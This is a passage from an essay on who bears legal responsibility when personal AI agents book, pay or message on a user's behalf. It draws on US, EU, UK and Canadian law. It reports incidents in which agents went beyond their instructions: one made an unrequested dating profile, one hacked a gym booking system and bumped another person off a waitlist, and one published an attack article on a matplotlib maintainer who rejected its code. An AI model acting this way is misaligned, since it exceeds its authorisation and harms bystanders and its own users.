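US law deals more directly with software that makes agreements. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as an automated means of starting an action or responding to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of it or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

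The model law's drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool and said that the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

Suppose the user tells the agent to book a table for six with a deposit of up to $60, and it picks a restaurant the user dislikes. The user is probably bound by the booking, because the agent did what it had permission to do. The case is harder if the agent pays $600. If a human assistant had done this, the restaurant would usually have to show that the user had authorised the payment or led the restaurant to believe so. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, doesn't recognise a computer program as an agent in this sense. The user could argue that the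 payment wasn't their act, and the restaurant could reply that the user chose the tool and gave it a card. I don't think the statute settles who should win.

Section 10 of the model law lets people out of some mistakes. An individual who makes an error while dealing with *another* person's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. After discovering the error, the individual must:

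- promptly tell the other person about it, and that they didn't intend to be bound
- take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or destroy it if the other person asks
- not have benefited from it

A company can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but the right protects people only from somebody else's software. A guest who accidentally agrees to buy a $90 ticket from the user's agent may be able to cancel the purchase, but if the agent buys the wrong ticket by itself, the user usually has to rely on the general law of mistake.

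That law is strict when only one side is mistaken. In the United States, the mistake must generally concern a basic assumption and make a material difference, and the mistaken party must not have taken on the risk. Enforcing the contract must also be unconscionable, unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A small restaurant has reason to suspect a mistake if it receives a booking for 600 people, but not if it receives one for the wrong Friday.

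A case from finance shows that undoing a mistake can itself break an agreement. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a technical failure, and the trading platform reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid and that the platform had broken its own agreement by reversing the trades. Because the programs had no knowledge or intentions, the majority considered what the programmer had known.

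Few of these rules apply to Maya's dinner. The American model law covers only business, commercial and governmental transactions. English courts treat private hospitality similarly. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), Lord Justice Atkin gave an accepted invitation as an example of an agreement that ordinarily isn't a contract, so Maya can't sue a guest who doesn't turn up. The user therefore needs no legal remedy to back out, though the law can't make doing so less awkward.

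Even among purchases, those for social plans can be harder to undo. EU consumers can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover catering or leisure services booked for a specific date. A user could usually return a jacket the agent bought for the dinner, but couldn't use this right to cancel a prepaid meal.

### Signed payment authorisations

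When a user and a restaurant disagree about what an agent had permission to buy, both need evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, provides it through cryptographic signatures. Users can sign an approval for the exact items and price if they are present, or sign a standing rule in advance that lets the agent buy later under conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date.

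Such a signature is good evidence that a particular key signed particular terms and that nobody changed them afterwards, but weak evidence that the user read the terms or understood what they allowed. Suppose the user signs for "a table for six on Friday, deposit up to $60", and the agent books a ten o'clock table across town with a non-refundable $60 deposit. The record would help the restaurant because the booking met the signed conditions, though it would help the user if the agent had paid $90.

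Signed records could therefore make honest mistakes harder to contest. Some participants in Yang's study asked for a cancellation letter but approved and sent a suspension letter, and a signed record of that approval would have been evidence against them. A fairer record would include both the original instruction and the final text, so that whoever settled the dispute could compare them.

Bank rules may not protect the user either. In the United States, consumers have some protection against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. This generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. How this applies to software is unclear, so a user who connects an agent to a bank account may not get a refund.

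As far as I know, no comparable system exists for personal messages, and it's hard to say who would want one, since friends don't usually settle a misunderstanding by checking signatures.

### Two agents that went further than their users had asked

In the best-known case of a personal agent doing something social that its user hadn't directly requested, Jack Luo's agent made him a dating profile after he told it to join Moltbook and other platforms. According to The Star, Luo had wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do, and found out about the profile only once the agent was looking for dates on MoltMatch, a site run by the company Nectar AI where agents seek partners for their users.

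Luo could presumably correct the agent and remove the profile. He told AFP he was looking for love, but he had no match yet, so he probably didn't have to disappoint anybody. If the agent had arranged a date, deleting the profile would have left a stranger waiting. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also covers the case, but it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

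An agent booking gym classes in Melbourne harmed another person more directly. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) retells a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about Andrew, an employee of an AI company. He asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him a place in a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It then removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew hadn't asked it to do.

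According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent said "sorry about that" after trying to move its user, Andrew, up the waitlist. This suggests that Andrew learned of the attempt from the agent itself. The gym could cancel the early bookings. It could also restore the other person's lost place if it found out before the class, but afterwards it could offer them a free session at most.

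Andrew's case is more worrying than Luo's because his instruction was much narrower. Nobody who asks for a place in a class means to take it from whoever is ahead of them. A standing rule about which websites the agent may use wouldn't have helped, because the agent was supposed to use the gym's. In *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, Gupta (2026) treats the case as a warning to small businesses with similar security gaps. Better security would have protected the other gym member even if Andrew had never checked what his agent did.

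These reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because journalists cover agents that hack gyms or invent dating profiles and rarely cover ordinary mistakes, such as accepting a dinner invitation the user didn't want. Ordinary mistakes are probably much more common, and people settle them privately.

### Who answers to the other party

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent it uses in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and it should correct a faulty agent quickly. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

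The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. Another law firm's note, Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), takes the guidance and a research paper the authority published with it as signs that enforcement will get more attention.

A Canadian tribunal had reached much the same conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers, and Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

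Both examples concern a company's agent talking to the company's customers, whereas Maya is dealing with a friend, not a business. The British guidance could still help the user, who is a customer of the business that makes the agent. In one of its examples, a service that uses an AI agent to find deals should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. By the same standard, an agent that favours partner restaurants would have to tell its user so, and the user could complain to the authority if it didn't.

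The other party could hold the user, the provider or nobody responsible. Between friends it will nearly always be the user, whatever the law is. Maya knows the user and will blame them for a thoughtless message, as she would if the user's flatmate had sent it from the user's phone. I think this is mostly fair, because the user, unlike Maya, chose the agent, benefits from it and can stop it. Blaming the user is less reasonable when the agent ignores a clear instruction or breaks into a booking system that the user only wanted it to use. The user still owes the other person an explanation, but has a good claim that the provider should bear the cost.

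Courts could struggle to divide responsibility this way. David Krueger, a computer scientist whom AFP interviewed about the dating profiles, asked whether an agent had misbehaved because it was poorly designed or because its user had told it to. Answering that question requires records of the user's instructions and the agent's actions, which the other party does not have.

The provider's liability also depends on the kind of harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable for injuries, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover embarrassment or a weakened friendship. The data protection regulation allows compensation for non-material harm, but only if someone has broken its rules and the person can prove that the breach harmed them.

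Sometimes the other party can't find anyone to complain to. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is a first-hand account by a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the change. The agent then published an article attacking his character. At first he didn't know who owned the agent. The operator later came forward, according to the title of a follow-up post.

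This is his own account of a dispute he was part of, and whether the operator wanted such an article is a separate question. But it shows that an operator's legal responsibility is of little use to someone who can't identify the operator. He could reply on his blog, but most people who receive an unpleasant message from an agent have no audience, and their loss is usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

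Disclosure would help with the simplest part of this problem. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The requirement is less clear when the agent writes as the user, from the user's account. Maya would also need a way to reach the user without the agent, since an agent that misread her first message may misread her complaint.

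June Chong, the model whose photos AFP found on MoltMatch, had no such route. The profile, under the name June Wu, had nine matches and was the third "most wanted" on the site. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation in Hong Kong, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake account on X. If so, the agent may have done what its user wanted, and the user had good reason to stay hidden. Chong wanted the profile taken down. Nectar AI, MoltMatch and X had not replied to AFP's requests for comment when it published the story.
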